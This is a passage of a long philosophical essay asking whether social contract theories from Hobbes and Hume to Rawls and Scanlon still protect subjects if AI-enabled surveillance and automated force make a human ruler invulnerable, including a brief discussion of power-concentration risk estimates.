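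According to nonplus, most of this risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely scenarios, an autocratic state gets ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, because his own government can notice him becoming too powerful and stop him. The history of the East India Company offers some support for this. Mukunda writes that it had an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's, yet the British government took over its army and lands after the Indian rebellion of 1857. Today's AI companies have no armies, although Mukunda suggests that drones may make soldiers less necessary.

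The essay's 23 per cent estimate leaves out a less extreme outcome that may be more likely, in which a dictator is safe from his own people but not from his neighbours. He would not count because he would not control humanity's future. He would need only enough loyal machines to police one country, and they would not have to be better than another state's machines. He could use them against people he had already disarmed, through networks and cameras he already controlled.

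Ordinary citizens would therefore probably be the first to lose their power to hurt a ruler. His generals and police chiefs would lose theirs when he could do without them. He would find it much harder to become invulnerable to a rival great power, since it has its own data centres and spies, and perhaps nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Smaller states would be somewhere in between, depending on whether they had a powerful ally or could buy good enough AI.

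The ruler's neighbours would then still have bargaining power, and would probably use it to protect their own borders and trade. His subjects could ask them for help, but would be relying on foreign governments that might find him useful.

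## Does justice lapse towards those who cannot retaliate?

Subjects who could no longer hurt their ruler might still complain that he was treating them unjustly. Some philosophers would say this complaint makes no sense, because people need rules of justice only where they can hurt one another. The idea is at least as old as Plato, and its supporters have usually explained it by imagining someone too powerful to need the rules.

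### Glaucon's challenge

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon sets out a common view of justice. On this view, the best thing is to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst is to be wronged and have no means of revenge. Most people cannot count on the first and have good reason to fear the second, so they agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. A man who could do wrong safely "would be mad" to join such an agreement.

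Glaucon then tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd gets himself sent to the palace as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man with such a ring would behave exactly like an unjust one. If he refused to use it, people would privately think him a fool, but they would praise him in public for fear of being wronged themselves.

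The ring gives the shepherd secrecy rather than strength, so the story also supports Hobbes's claim that the weak can kill the strong by plotting. Once the shepherd is king, anyone who found a second ring could kill him as easily as he killed the old king. To be sure of gaining by staying out of the agreement, he would have to be safe from everyone for the rest of his life.

Glaucon says he does not believe this view himself. He wants Socrates to prove that justice is good for the just man even when it brings him no reward, and Socrates spends much of the dialogue arguing that an unjust man's soul is disordered. If Socrates is right, the shepherd has a reason to leave the king alone, but that reason is the shepherd's own good and has little to do with any claim the king has on him.

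### Hobbes on irresistible power

Hobbes thought that no human being had ever been as strong as Glaucon's man, but he held that irresistible power would give such a man a right to rule. He argues in chapter 15 of *De Cive* that everyone by nature had a right to rule everyone else, and that people gave it up only because they feared one another. If one man had been able to resist all the others together, "there had been no cause why he should part with that Right". Hobbes repeats the argument in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, where he says that such a man could have ruled and defended everyone "according to his own discretion".

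According to Hobbes, God's right to rule rests on the same kind of power, and he illustrates this with the biblical story of Job. Job asks why he is suffering when he has done nothing wrong, and God answers by describing his power. Hobbes concludes that God may afflict innocent people, and that they owe him obedience because they are too weak to resist.

A man with irresistible power would have no duties of justice to anyone else, because Hobbes ties injustice to broken agreements. In chapter 3 of *De Cive*, Hobbes says that we can injure only people to whom we have promised or given something. If we hurt anyone else and he complains, Hobbes thinks we may answer, "What art thou to me?" An irresistible ruler has promised his subjects nothing, so he can damage them without injuring them in Hobbes's sense.

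Hobbes's rule against cruelty would not protect the ruler's subjects much either, because he defines cruelty as revenge that serves no future good. A ruler who drove people off their land because he wanted it would not be cruel by this definition.

### The circumstances of justice

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that justice owes all its merit to being useful. By justice he mainly meant rules about property and promises. He tested his claim by imagining conditions in which those rules would be useless:

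- If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need to own anything.
- If people cared about others as much as about themselves, they would share freely, as families sometimes do.
- After a shipwreck, nobody blames the survivors for grabbing whatever will keep them alive, whoever owned it before.
- A good man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he can find.

Ordinary life falls between these extremes. People are somewhat selfish and goods are somewhat scarce, so they benefit from knowing what belongs to whom.

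Philosophers now call such conditions the circumstances of justice. The American philosopher John Rawls, crediting Hume, listed them in section 22 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People live in the same territory at the same time, they have different plans, and there aren't enough resources for all the plans to succeed. Rawls added that people have roughly similar powers, or at least that no one can dominate the rest, and that others can combine to block anyone's plans. This is very close to rough equality of vulnerability, although Rawls derived his principles from people's standing as equal moral persons, not their strength.

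These conditions may explain why people need rules, but not whom the rules protect. If a sinking ship has too few lifeboats, the passengers need a rule about who gets a seat. A passenger too frail to fight for a seat may still have a claim to one.

### Hume's weak creatures

Hume made strength a condition of being owed justice. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. He wrote that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

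This case differs from Hume's earlier ones. When goods are as plentiful as air, nobody loses anything if there are no rules of property, but the weak creatures would lose a great deal. The rules are therefore useless only to their masters. For Hume, justice depends on its usefulness to the public, so the creatures fall outside it only if they are not part of the public. He held that they were not, because society "supposes a degree of equality". Critics dispute whether the society that justice protects excludes weak creatures.

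Hume then compared the creatures with three real groups. He thought animals were plainly in this position, though he left it to others to decide how far animals have reason.

Hume's remarks on Native Americans are more damaging to his argument. He wrote that the Europeans' superiority "tempted us to imagine" that they stood above Native Americans as people stand above animals, and made them throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". "Imagine" suggests that the Europeans were wrong about how weak Native Americans were, and in many places they certainly were. In 1763 an alliance of Native nations captured eight British forts, and later that year the king barred settlers from the land west of the Appalachian Mountains, partly to avoid another such war. This supports Hume's view that people respect the property of those who can fight back. But it also shows that the strong are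 poor judges of who is too weak to deserve justice, since they profit from finding others weak. Hume expected humanity to protect people whom justice did not, but by his own account the Europeans abandoned both at the same time.

His third case was women. He wrote that many nations had reduced them to something like slavery, and that men were physically strong enough to maintain this "severe tyranny" as long as they were united. But he thought women could usually break up the men's alliance through charm and skill, and so share in all the rights of society. This was far too optimistic even about his own country, where the law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. Still, a strong group may have to stay united, and the weak can gain power by dividing it.

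Women may be the reason Hume discussed equality. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* made moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness conditions of justice but did not mention equality. It also included a chapter on the special duties of chastity that society imposed on women. Baier thinks Hume came to wonder whether women could have been parties to rules that served men so well. If so, he may have been describing what happens to people who have no part in making the rules, without approving of it.

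### Future generations, disabled people and animals

People who are not yet born cannot threaten us. If we bury dangerous waste in cheap containers that will leak in 250 years, the victims will have no way to punish us. In "Circumstances of Justice and Future Generations" (1978), the British political philosopher Brian Barry raised this as an objection to the view that justice requires roughly equal power. If that view were right, we could not treat future people unjustly, whatever we left them. Barry thought we could treat them unjustly, so he rejected the requirement.

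One possible answer is that generations overlap. Our children can hurt us when we are old, and they have reason to demand that we leave them a world they can safely pass on, because their own children will demand the same of them. But this pressure may fade quickly. Suppose each generation can make its parents bear half of any loss it expects to face. Over ten generations, only about a thousandth of the loss from the leak would reach us.

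Disabled people are a harder case for anyone who believes justice depends on agreement. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says there is no law over children or people with severe mental disabilities, any more than over animals, because they cannot make covenants. He means that nobody should blame them for breaking the law. But under his definition of injury, a man who attacks someone with whom he has no agreement damages the victim and injures only the sovereign. A disabled woman's protection would then depend on the sovereign choosing to forbid such attacks.

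The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theories fail to separate the question of who makes the rules from the question of whom the rules are for. The rules may still exist for a person who could never take part in bargaining. One of her examples is Sesha Kittay, who has severe physical and mental disabilities and will always need care. Nussbaum thinks society owes Kittay good care as a matter of justice, even if she never contributes to the economy. Nussbaum also notes that people are often less able to contribute because of how others have built their surroundings. For example, a man who uses a wheelchair may be unable to reach his office only because the city has no ramps.

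Nussbaum takes a similar view of animals. If we say only that we should feel compassion for a beaten dog, we leave out that someone has wronged it. This matters in practice because a person who gives out of compassion may stop when his feelings change, but he must still give what he owes.

### Replies on Hume's behalf

Hume's defenders usually reply that he excluded the weak from justice but not from morality. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac 2015) notes that Hume's rules of justice protect only external goods, and not the body or the mind. On this reading, he never said that we may torture weak creatures, and we can condemn anyone who tortures them. This is a fair defence of Hume's character, but people can starve when somebody takes the fields they live on, even if nobody intends to be cruel. The settlers in Tasmania mostly wanted land, and the people who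 lost it needed secure property as well as kindness.

Another reply is that the weak can make their resentment felt through other people. In the early 1790s hundreds of thousands of people in Britain stopped buying sugar that enslaved people had produced. Most of the enslaved had no direct way to punish a merchant in Bristol, but his customers did. So fewer groups may be in the position of Hume's creatures than first appears. Such help works only while the strong need the sympathisers, as the merchants needed customers, and while the sympathisers stay interested.

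Anyone may also become weak. A healthy man could have a stroke tomorrow, so he has a selfish reason to support laws that protect disabled people. This is a good reason, but it covers only the kinds of weakness he might suffer himself, so it does not extend to pigs or to people born 300 years from now.

### If AI gave some people lords

In *De Cive*, Hobbes briefly imagines a man "from whom his subjects malice could not lye hid" and whom no human power could resist. His subjects would not need to swear oaths, because he could punish every broken promise. AI surveillance and automated guards might give a ruler something like both powers. But Hobbes does not explain there what would make such a man keep his own promises.

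On Hobbes's view, the man's subjects could claim very little from him. They would keep their natural right to protect themselves, but this is only a liberty to try, and nobody else has a duty to help them succeed. Hume would let them claim gentle treatment, and they could rightly call their ruler inhuman if he refused it, but they could not claim property. If his machines did all the work and he paid everyone an income, they would hold that income only by his permission, as Hume's weak creatures hold their possessions.

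Hume's condition is strict, however, because the creatures he imagines cannot resist at all. If subjects could still occasionally harm their ruler, or he sometimes needed their work, he would owe them justice even on Hume's view. The more immediate danger is that powerful people will decide too early that everyone else has become harmless, as Europeans did with Native Americans.

Several lords of similar strength would still need rules for dealing with each other. Baier observes that children have rights under laws that only adults make, and the lords could protect the rest of us similarly. But they could also withdraw that protection without asking us. Adults have more reason to keep their promises to children than the lords would have to keep theirs to us, because children grow up and may have to look after the adults.

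### What humanity is worth

Economists have measured something like Hume's humanity with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger who can do nothing about it. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011), a review of more than a hundred such experiments, found that players gave away about 28 per cent on average and that roughly a third gave nothing. So people show some kindness to the powerless, but far fewer players gave anything when John List let them take the stranger's money as well (*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, 2007). Hume's lords can also take, and they would have much more to gain than the players did.

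How people treat animals is a better guide to the long run, and it is not encouraging. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries now have broader ones. So compassion sometimes leads people to pass laws protecting creatures that could never demand them. But people also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after a life in cramped sheds. The people who buy the meat include some who would be horrified to see someone hurt their own dog, but who never see the pigs they eat.

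Zagorac finds the same pattern in Hume's account of humanity, a feeling that extends to every thinking being but mostly leads people to help those close to them. Hume praises helping strangers but does not generally require it. Zagorac adds that people often excuse themselves by assuming that someone nearer will help, and that the need for protection grows as fewer people can provide it. This would matter more if a few lords ruled with AI, because they might seldom meet the people whose work they no longer needed, and nobody else could help those people if the lords did not.

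The best reason for hope is that kindness might cost rulers very little. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces now, and a ruler could give that much away. Hume thought that people would have no use for property if everything were abundant, so losing it might matter less. But he also noticed that people claim whatever remains scarce, so a dry country might treat water as property but not land. Food could become almost free while good land stayed scarce. A fairly kind ruler might then feed everyone well and still take their homes when he wanted the land.

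## Which social contract theories need rough equality?

On Hume's view, a ruler who fed his powerless subjects and then took their homes might be inhumane, but he would not be unjust. Locke, Kant and Rawls would all call him unjust. They disagree with Hume largely about what makes people equal. If people are equal because they can hurt or help one another, the ruler's machines could end that equality, but not if people are equal because they can reason and choose, or because God made them. In that case the ruler would have the same duties to his subjects as before, though nobody may be able to make him fulfill them.

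### Terms that follow power

On the factual reading of Hobbes, people are equal only because they can kill one another, so an invulnerable ruler has no reason to accept equal terms. His subjects would still owe him no obedience if he abandoned them, because for Hobbes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, political obligation ends when protection ceases. But this does not help them much if he can punish them anyway.

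The American economist James Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, built a theory on unequal power. In the fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, he warns that a theory that assumes natural equality is easy to refute, because the assumption may be false. He therefore allows that people may differ in their abilities, tastes and surroundings, and asks what laws they would still agree to.

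Buchanan begins with two people on an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from the other, until neither can do better by changing his own behaviour. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution", a term he takes from his colleague Winston Bush. It may be very unequal, but it is predictable enough to bargain from. Both islanders waste effort on theft and defence, so both would gain from a disarmament agreement, even if neither thinks the other deserves what he has.

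The agreement will not necessarily let people keep what they produce. Suppose one islander has poor land and lives better by stealing than he could by farming. He will not promise to stop unless his neighbour first gives him something, such as a share of the good land. In this theory, his claim to help depends on his ability to steal, so he loses that claim if his neighbour builds a wall he cannot climb.

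In his fifth chapter, Buchanan explains how a change in power can reopen the bargain. In his example, A would get 10 units in anarchy and B would get 2. Peace is worth 5 more to each, so they settle on 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that they would do equally well in anarchy, with 6 units each. He now expects B to stop respecting the old terms, and may agree to 13 for himself and 9 for B. In a large society, Buchanan expects the pressure to change the terms to come through the state, which grows reluctant to enforce rights that are far from what people could get in anarchy.

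The same reasoning works in the other direction. Suppose automated guards change the outcome of anarchy to 14 for A and nothing for B. If A and B again share the gains from peace equally, A gets 18 and B gets 4. B might even propose the new terms himself, for fear of something worse.

When the gap is large enough, the strong could kill the weak but may prefer to take most of what they produce. Buchanan thinks the two sides might then agree to something like a contract of slavery, in which the weak work and keep a little more than they need to survive, and the strong spend less on force. He concedes that this is a "somewhat tortuous" account of slavery, but he wanted a theory that covered every case.

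Buchanan's theory allows a worse outcome than slavery, in which the strong eliminate the weak and keep the land for themselves. A master who offers even the terms of slavery must want something from the slave. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, reports Buchanan's later view that slavery resembles an exchange only if the slave keeps some control over what he does. Someone with no discretion at all would be like a clock, which nobody can bargain with. A ruler whose machines do all the work doesn't need slaves, so elimination becomes more likely than slavery.

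Buchanan explained slavery without defending it. In a foreword to Buchanan's book, Hartmut Kliemt says that Buchanan's deepest concern was respect for each person's autonomy, which is closer to Kant than to Hobbes. But Buchanan also held that reforms need the agreement of everyone whose rights they change. Meadowcroft argues that abolishing slavery would therefore have required the slave owners' consent. He proposes adding a right of exit, so that a bargain counts as consensual only if the weaker party is free to leave. This is a sensible way to tell consent from submission, but an invulnerable master could refuse to let anyone go.

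### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to reach fairer terms from similar assumptions. Margaret Moore describes the aim of his *Morals by Agreement* (1986) as deriving principles of justice from the choices of rational, self-interested people. Gauthier argued that people benefit from being disposed to keep fair bargains, because others will cooperate with those they can trust.

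Gauthier thought a slave contract failed this test. According to Meadowcroft, he pointed out that slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards, so the slaves had no reason of their own to keep the bargain. He concluded that people will keep an agreement willingly only if neither side used force to improve its position beforehand.

His rule against doing so is the Lockean proviso, adapted from Locke. It forbids making other people worse off, unless that is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning 1990) explains that Gauthier distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to better it. The test is how the other person would have fared if one had not been there. Pushing a man into a river makes him worse off, but walking past a man who fell in by himself does not, because he would have drowned even if no one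 had walked past. A master who takes a farmer's crop clearly breaks the rule.

Suppose the two people in Buchanan's example would have had 9 and 7 units if they had never met. Under the proviso, they bargain from those figures and ignore what each could take by force. Gauthier's bargaining rule minimises the largest concession anyone makes, measured as a share of what that person could have hoped to gain. In a case this simple, the rule divides the gains equally. The table compares the results.

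| Starting point for the bargain | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Anarchy before the guards (10 and 2) | 15 | 7 |
| Anarchy with A's automated guards (14 and 0) | 18 | 4 |
| Gauthier's proviso (9 and 7) | 12 | 10 |

Before A has the guards, the proviso leaves him with 3 fewer units, but he still gets more than the 10 he would get by fighting. Once he has the guards, he can get 14 without any agreement, so he loses by accepting 12. Gauthier has to explain why a self-interested person would accept less.

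He answers that willing cooperation is worth more than forced labour, since people who feel exploited work badly and leave when they can. That is often true, but it gives A a reason only if A wants B's cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians usually presume that people want the benefits of social interaction when they can have them without sacrificing their own interests. Someone with enough machines may get nearly all those benefits without other people.

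Gauthier wrote that among unequals one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and "would have no reason to refrain". He did not require people to be equally strong, because he thought complementary abilities could also give them reason to cooperate. A farmer who could easily beat his doctor in a fight still has good reason to treat her fairly, because he needs her skills. But AI could both replace the doctor and protect the farmer, which would weaken his reason to treat her fairly.

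Critics object that Gauthier's proviso assumes the morality he set out to derive. A purely selfish bargainer would count his weapons among his advantages. To make him ignore them, we have to make the moral judgement that he has no right to what he gains by force. Buchanan attacked the proviso's baseline more directly. In a reply that Meadowcroft reports, he said that a slave with a master nearby has no independent life available, and so nothing to compare slavery with. This reasoning lets the master profit from having removed the slave's alternatives. The conclusion is repellent, but it is hard to reject without a moral premise. Gauthier seems to need such a premise, at least for people who would gain more from force than from cooperation.

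### Equality that does not depend on strength

John Locke thought that people were equal before they agreed to anything. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that God made them all, that they belong to him and not to each other, and that natural law forbids them to harm one another. He accepted that they differ in age, virtue and talent, but held that they are equal because nobody is born with authority over anyone else. If Locke is right about God, even an invulnerable ruler is bound by the same natural law as his subjects.

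Locke also said that the law of nature would be "in vain" if nobody in the state of nature had the power to enforce it, so he gave everyone a right to punish those who break it. Under his theory, the victims of an invulnerable ruler would still have that right but no way to use it.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the agreement itself makes people equal. People who are unequal in strength or intelligence become equal by convention and right by making laws together that apply to everyone. But he thought this would work only if no citizen was rich enough to buy another, or so poor that he had to sell himself. He expected events to keep destroying equality, and wanted legislators to keep restoring it. So Rousseau needs something like equal power to keep a republic going, but not to explain why citizens deserve an equal say.

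Immanuel Kant based equality on freedom. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he held that every human being has a right to be free from other people's control, as far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone. He thought a contract to give up all one's freedom was void, because whoever made it would no longer be a person who could keep it. He applied this equality inconsistently, denying women and servants the vote.

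In a 1793 essay with a section directed against Hobbes, Kant insisted that subjects have rights against their ruler that they cannot lose. But he denied that they may defend those rights by force, and called the freedom to criticise the ruler in writing their only safeguard. Subjects therefore may not enforce their rights even when they are strong enough to do so. An invulnerable ruler would owe them as much as a weak one, though he would have even less to fear from ignoring their criticism.

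John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own talents, wealth or place in society. They would not know whether they were the invulnerable party or one of its victims, so they could not bargain for terms that favour the strong. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. His view rules out the way Buchanan's islanders settle their terms.

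For Rawls, people are equal because they can form a view of what is good for them and have a sense of justice. He calls these two capacities moral personality. They come in degrees, but Rawls requires only a minimum. He compares this to being inside a circle, since a point near the edge is just as much inside as a point at the centre. Infants qualify because someone can have the capacities without having developed them yet. A superhuman strategist would get no extra rights for being further above the minimum.

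The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups T. M. Scanlon with Rawls as a leading Kantian contractualist. Scanlon replaced the imaginary choice with a test of justification. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The test applies to people because they can understand and assess reasons.

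One of Scanlon's examples involves an actor who is very close to invulnerable. People in a county are negotiating over water, and one landowner already controls most of it. He does not need anyone's cooperation, and he gets angry when people question his position. Scanlon says that it would be reasonable for a neighbour to insist on a minimum supply for everyone, but that it might not be rational, because the landowner might react by leaving everybody worse off. That risk may keep her from making the claim, but it does not weaken it.

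### Justification, motivation and stability

The water example helps to separate three things that people may want from a social contract theory:

- Justification is what makes a rule right. Everyone needs water, and the neighbours could reasonably reject any rule that left them without it.
- Motivation is what would get the landowner to obey the rule. It might be conscience, affection, fear or the hope of something in return.
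- Stability is whether people would go on supporting the rule over time, for example after the landowner's son inherited the farm.

Contractarians use self-interest for all three. This is a strength when people need one another, because the argument for a rule also gives them a reason to keep it. But if the landowner has nothing to gain from restraint, contractarians lose both the justification for it and the motivation.

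Contractualists can still say that the landowner acts wrongly, but they have more trouble explaining why he would stop. Scanlon thinks that people have reason to want to be able to justify themselves to others, and many powerful people do seem to want this. Even tyrants often make excuses. But an excuse may satisfy the person who makes it without helping anyone else, and some people never feel the need for one.

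Rawls treated stability as a separate problem. After setting out his principles, he asked whether people who grew up under them would come to support them. He thought they usually would, because people tend to return good treatment. Children learn to love parents who love them, and adults become attached to institutions that treat them well. He accepted that some people might still find nothing good in being just, and thought that society could force them to comply, though society could not force someone invulnerable.

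In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished this sort of support from a truce that depends on a balance of power. His example was sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but either would stop if it became dominant. Rawls wanted people to support just institutions for moral reasons, so that their support would continue even if their own side gained the upper hand. An invulnerable party would be the hardest case, because it would have no need for a truce.

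The objection that Rawls's theory depends on equal power after all is partly right, because he did not separate justification from stability completely. He thought people should not choose principles that they could not expect to keep, and an invulnerable person might refuse to keep them. But he was asking how people would behave if they had grown up in a just society, so a dictator who has already seized power is not evidence that his subjects chose the wrong principles. Rawls's answer offers little help once someone is invulnerable, which suggests that a society should teach justice before then.

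Even a theory that does not base equality on power may rely on power to keep a state together. Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent, because good laws would make their selfish aims check one another. Their state would fail if one devil had nothing more to fear from the rest.

### AI in public services

In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) use social contract theory to ask whether governments use AI legitimately. They compare the use of AI in areas such as welfare, policing and immigration with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick. For each theory, they consider whether authority follows proper rules and meets moral standards, and whether the people under it accept it as rightful. They also consider explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent (what reasonable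 people would agree to under fair conditions).

Chung and Schiff find problems under all five theories. Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by using what it provides, as long as they can leave. Someone who has to use an automated system to file taxes or claim welfare may have no realistic way out. Rousseau wanted citizens to make their own laws, but they can hardly have made a rule hidden in software that they have never seen. Hobbes's theory is easier to satisfy. Chung and Schiff suggest that a Hobbesian government could defend AI policing merely by showing that it reduced crime, even if it treated some communities unfairly.

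Their solution takes something from each theory:

- Hobbes: a named authority that is legally accountable for each system.
- Locke: ways to reverse decisions that affect people's rights.
- Rousseau: citizens' assemblies and public participation in design.
- Rawls: tests for unfair effects.
- Nozick: practical alternatives for people who do not want to deal with an AI system.

These proposals are mostly sensible, but the theories behind them conflict. Rawls's idea of fairness may require taxes that Nozick compared to forced labour, and a government would still have to choose between the two theories.

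Chung and Schiff treat AI systems as "structural mediators" of political power, not as moral agents. They worry that citizens cannot understand or challenge the decisions governments make with AI. They do not ask whether AI could make a ruler safe from those citizens, and their remedies assume it has not. For example, an invulnerable ruler could refuse an independent audit without risking the punishment that voters can impose on a minister.

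### The theories compared

| Theory | What makes the parties equal | What remains if one becomes invulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes, on the factual reading | Their ability to kill one another | Everyone else still has reason to agree, but the invulnerable party does not |
| Buchanan | Nothing, except that each has to agree to the terms | Worse terms for the weak, then slavery, and perhaps no agreement at all |
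| Gauthier | Similar or complementary abilities | Restraint for as long as the strong want willing cooperation |
| Locke | God made them all, and natural law gives none of them authority over the rest | Full rights, including a right to punish that nobody can use |
| Rousseau | The agreement itself | The principle that everyone should make the laws, but probably not the republic |
| Kant | Each person's right to freedom | Full rights against the ruler, which subjects can defend only by argument |
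| Rawls | The capacities for a sense of justice and a view of one's own good | The same principles, but stability depends on the strong party's sense of justice |
| Scanlon | The ability to understand and assess reasons | The same duties, but compliance depends on whether the strong party cares about justifying itself |

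## Does consent given from fear of a stronger party bind?

An invulnerable ruler could still ask his subjects to agree to his rule, and many would agree because they feared him or needed what he had. The question of whether such an agreement would bind them already mattered to Hobbes's first readers. Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, under a republic whose authority rested on Oliver Cromwell's army. A year earlier, the republic had ordered all adult men to promise it their loyalty. Royalists had to decide whether they owed anything to a government that had beheaded their king.

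### Hobbes on promises made in fear

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that promises made from fear bind in the state of nature. A prisoner of war whose captor trusts him to pay a ransom must pay it. A weak prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one must keep it, unless a new and just cause of fear arises. Even under a government, a man who buys off a thief with a promise of money owes it until the law releases him.

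Hobbes thinks a person can act from fear and still act freely. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he gives the example of a man who throws his goods into the sea because he is afraid the ship will sink. The man does it willingly and could have refused. A prisoner who promises a ransom also gets something in return, namely his life.

Chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* in the same edition, applies this to governments. People submit to sovereignty by acquisition because they fear a conqueror, and they agree to sovereignty by institution because they fear one another. "In both cases they do it for fear", Hobbes writes, so if fear cancelled promises, nobody under any government would have a duty to obey. The sovereign has the same rights in both cases, so a king who was chosen by one nation and conquered another may not use the conquest as a reason to demand more of the second.

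This is a good answer to anyone who says that fear always cancels consent. But people who set up a sovereign fear a danger he did not create, while a conquered people fear the man they are making the promise to, who could remove the danger by withdrawing.

### What the conqueror gets

For Hobbes, the right to rule comes from the promise that the defeated make after a battle, not from the victory itself. A captive in chains has promised nothing, so he may justly break out and kill his master. If a man surrenders without being promised his life, the victor may still kill him. The duty to obey begins only when the victor trusts the captive with bodily freedom and the captive promises not to run away or attack him.

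The victor needs a reason to make this bargain. Suppose he has 1,000 captives and needs 100 guards to keep them in chains, but only 10 to watch them once they have promised to stay. Their promise saves him 90 guards, and the captives can do more useful work unchained. He would lose both benefits if he killed them, or treated them so badly that they stopped keeping their word.

Hobbes does not state this calculation, but his exchange depends on something like it. A captor who has released a prisoner has kept his side of the bargain for good, whereas a conqueror has to go on sparing his subjects. Hobbes gives the subjects no right to punish him if he stops, or even to accuse him of injury, so their main protection is that he wants their service.

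### Robbers and brigands

In chapter 16 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke compares an unjust conqueror to a robber who breaks into a house and makes the owner sign it away with a dagger at his throat. He says the conqueror's larger number of followers can only make the crime worse. Promises extorted by force, he argues, "bind not at all". Someone who takes a horse by force has to give it back, and someone who extorts a promise has to release the person who made it.

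Locke allows a conqueror more if his war was just. Such a conqueror has absolute power over the lives of those who fought unjustly against him, but not over people who took no part or anyone's children. A father has no power over his child's life or liberty, so he cannot forfeit them. The descendants of people who were forced to submit may overthrow the government whenever they can, until they have freely consented to one. Locke thinks this consent requires at least laws that they or their representatives accepted freely, and property that nobody can take without their consent.

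Mack, in *An Introduction to the Political Thought of John Locke*, notes that Locke associated Hobbes with the idea that authority can rest on mere force. This is a little unfair to Hobbes, who says in chapter 20 of *Leviathan* that captives in chains owe nothing. Locke and Hobbes disagree more deeply about whether the robber does anything wrong. Locke thinks people have rights before there is any government, so the robber is taking what belongs to someone else. Hobbes thinks everyone in the state of nature has a right to everything, even to one another's bodies, so the robber was free to make his threat and may collect on the promise.

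Hobbes's rule can help the weak, since captors would have less reason to release prisoners if nobody expected ransoms to be paid. But it also gives people a reason to take prisoners. Modern treaty law is closer to Locke's view. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the United Nations Charter, so Hobbes's weak prince might no longer have to keep a treaty he made out of fear.

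Rousseau, in *The Social Contract*, denied that strength can create any duty. He held that yielding to force is an act of necessity, or at most of prudence. A traveller gives his purse to a brigand with a pistol, but he would have no duty to hand it over if he could hide it. If force did create a right, the right would pass to anyone strong enough to overthrow its holder, so calling it a right would add nothing to calling it force.

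Rousseau also attacked the exchange of freedom for life. He argued that nobody has a right to kill soldiers who have laid down their arms, so the victor has no such right to give up in exchange for their freedom. Even if he had that right, sparing them would be no favour, because he does so only when they are more useful to him alive. In Rousseau's view, the two sides are still at war, and the defeated have to obey only as far as the victor can force them.

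### Governments that began in force

If only free consent can create a duty to obey, very few governments have ever had a claim to obedience. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume accepted that the earliest governments needed consent, because people are too nearly equal in strength for one man to force the rest to obey. But he thought that almost every government in recorded history had begun in conquest or usurpation. He wrote that even in the revolution of 1688, which many of his readers regarded as a triumph of consent, the majority of a group of about seven hundred men made the decision for nearly ten million people.

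Hume challenged Locke's idea of tacit consent with the case of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. Staying aboard does not show that the man accepts the captain's authority, because his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Hume thought that a poor worker who spoke no foreign language was no freer to leave his country.

Hume thought we should obey governments because society could not survive without them. He thought we should keep promises for much the same reason, so he saw no point in basing one duty on the other. On this view, a government that began in violence can earn obedience by keeping the peace. Hume also observed that people eventually come to regard a conqueror's family as their lawful rulers, and consent because they think the family already has a title to rule. That is probably true, but people can get used to a bad government too.

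### Threats, offers and baselines

A dagger at the throat is an easy case of coercion, but a stronger party may instead offer something people badly want. Philosophers have tried to say exactly when such a proposal is coercive, and the vast majority have followed Robert Nozick's 1969 essay, according to *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010). On Nozick's test, as Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* explains it, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he accepts. Both definitions require a baseline situation to compare the result with.

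Nozick distinguished threats from offers by using two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the man or owning him. When the two baselines give different results, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one, so he concluded that the slave faces a threat.

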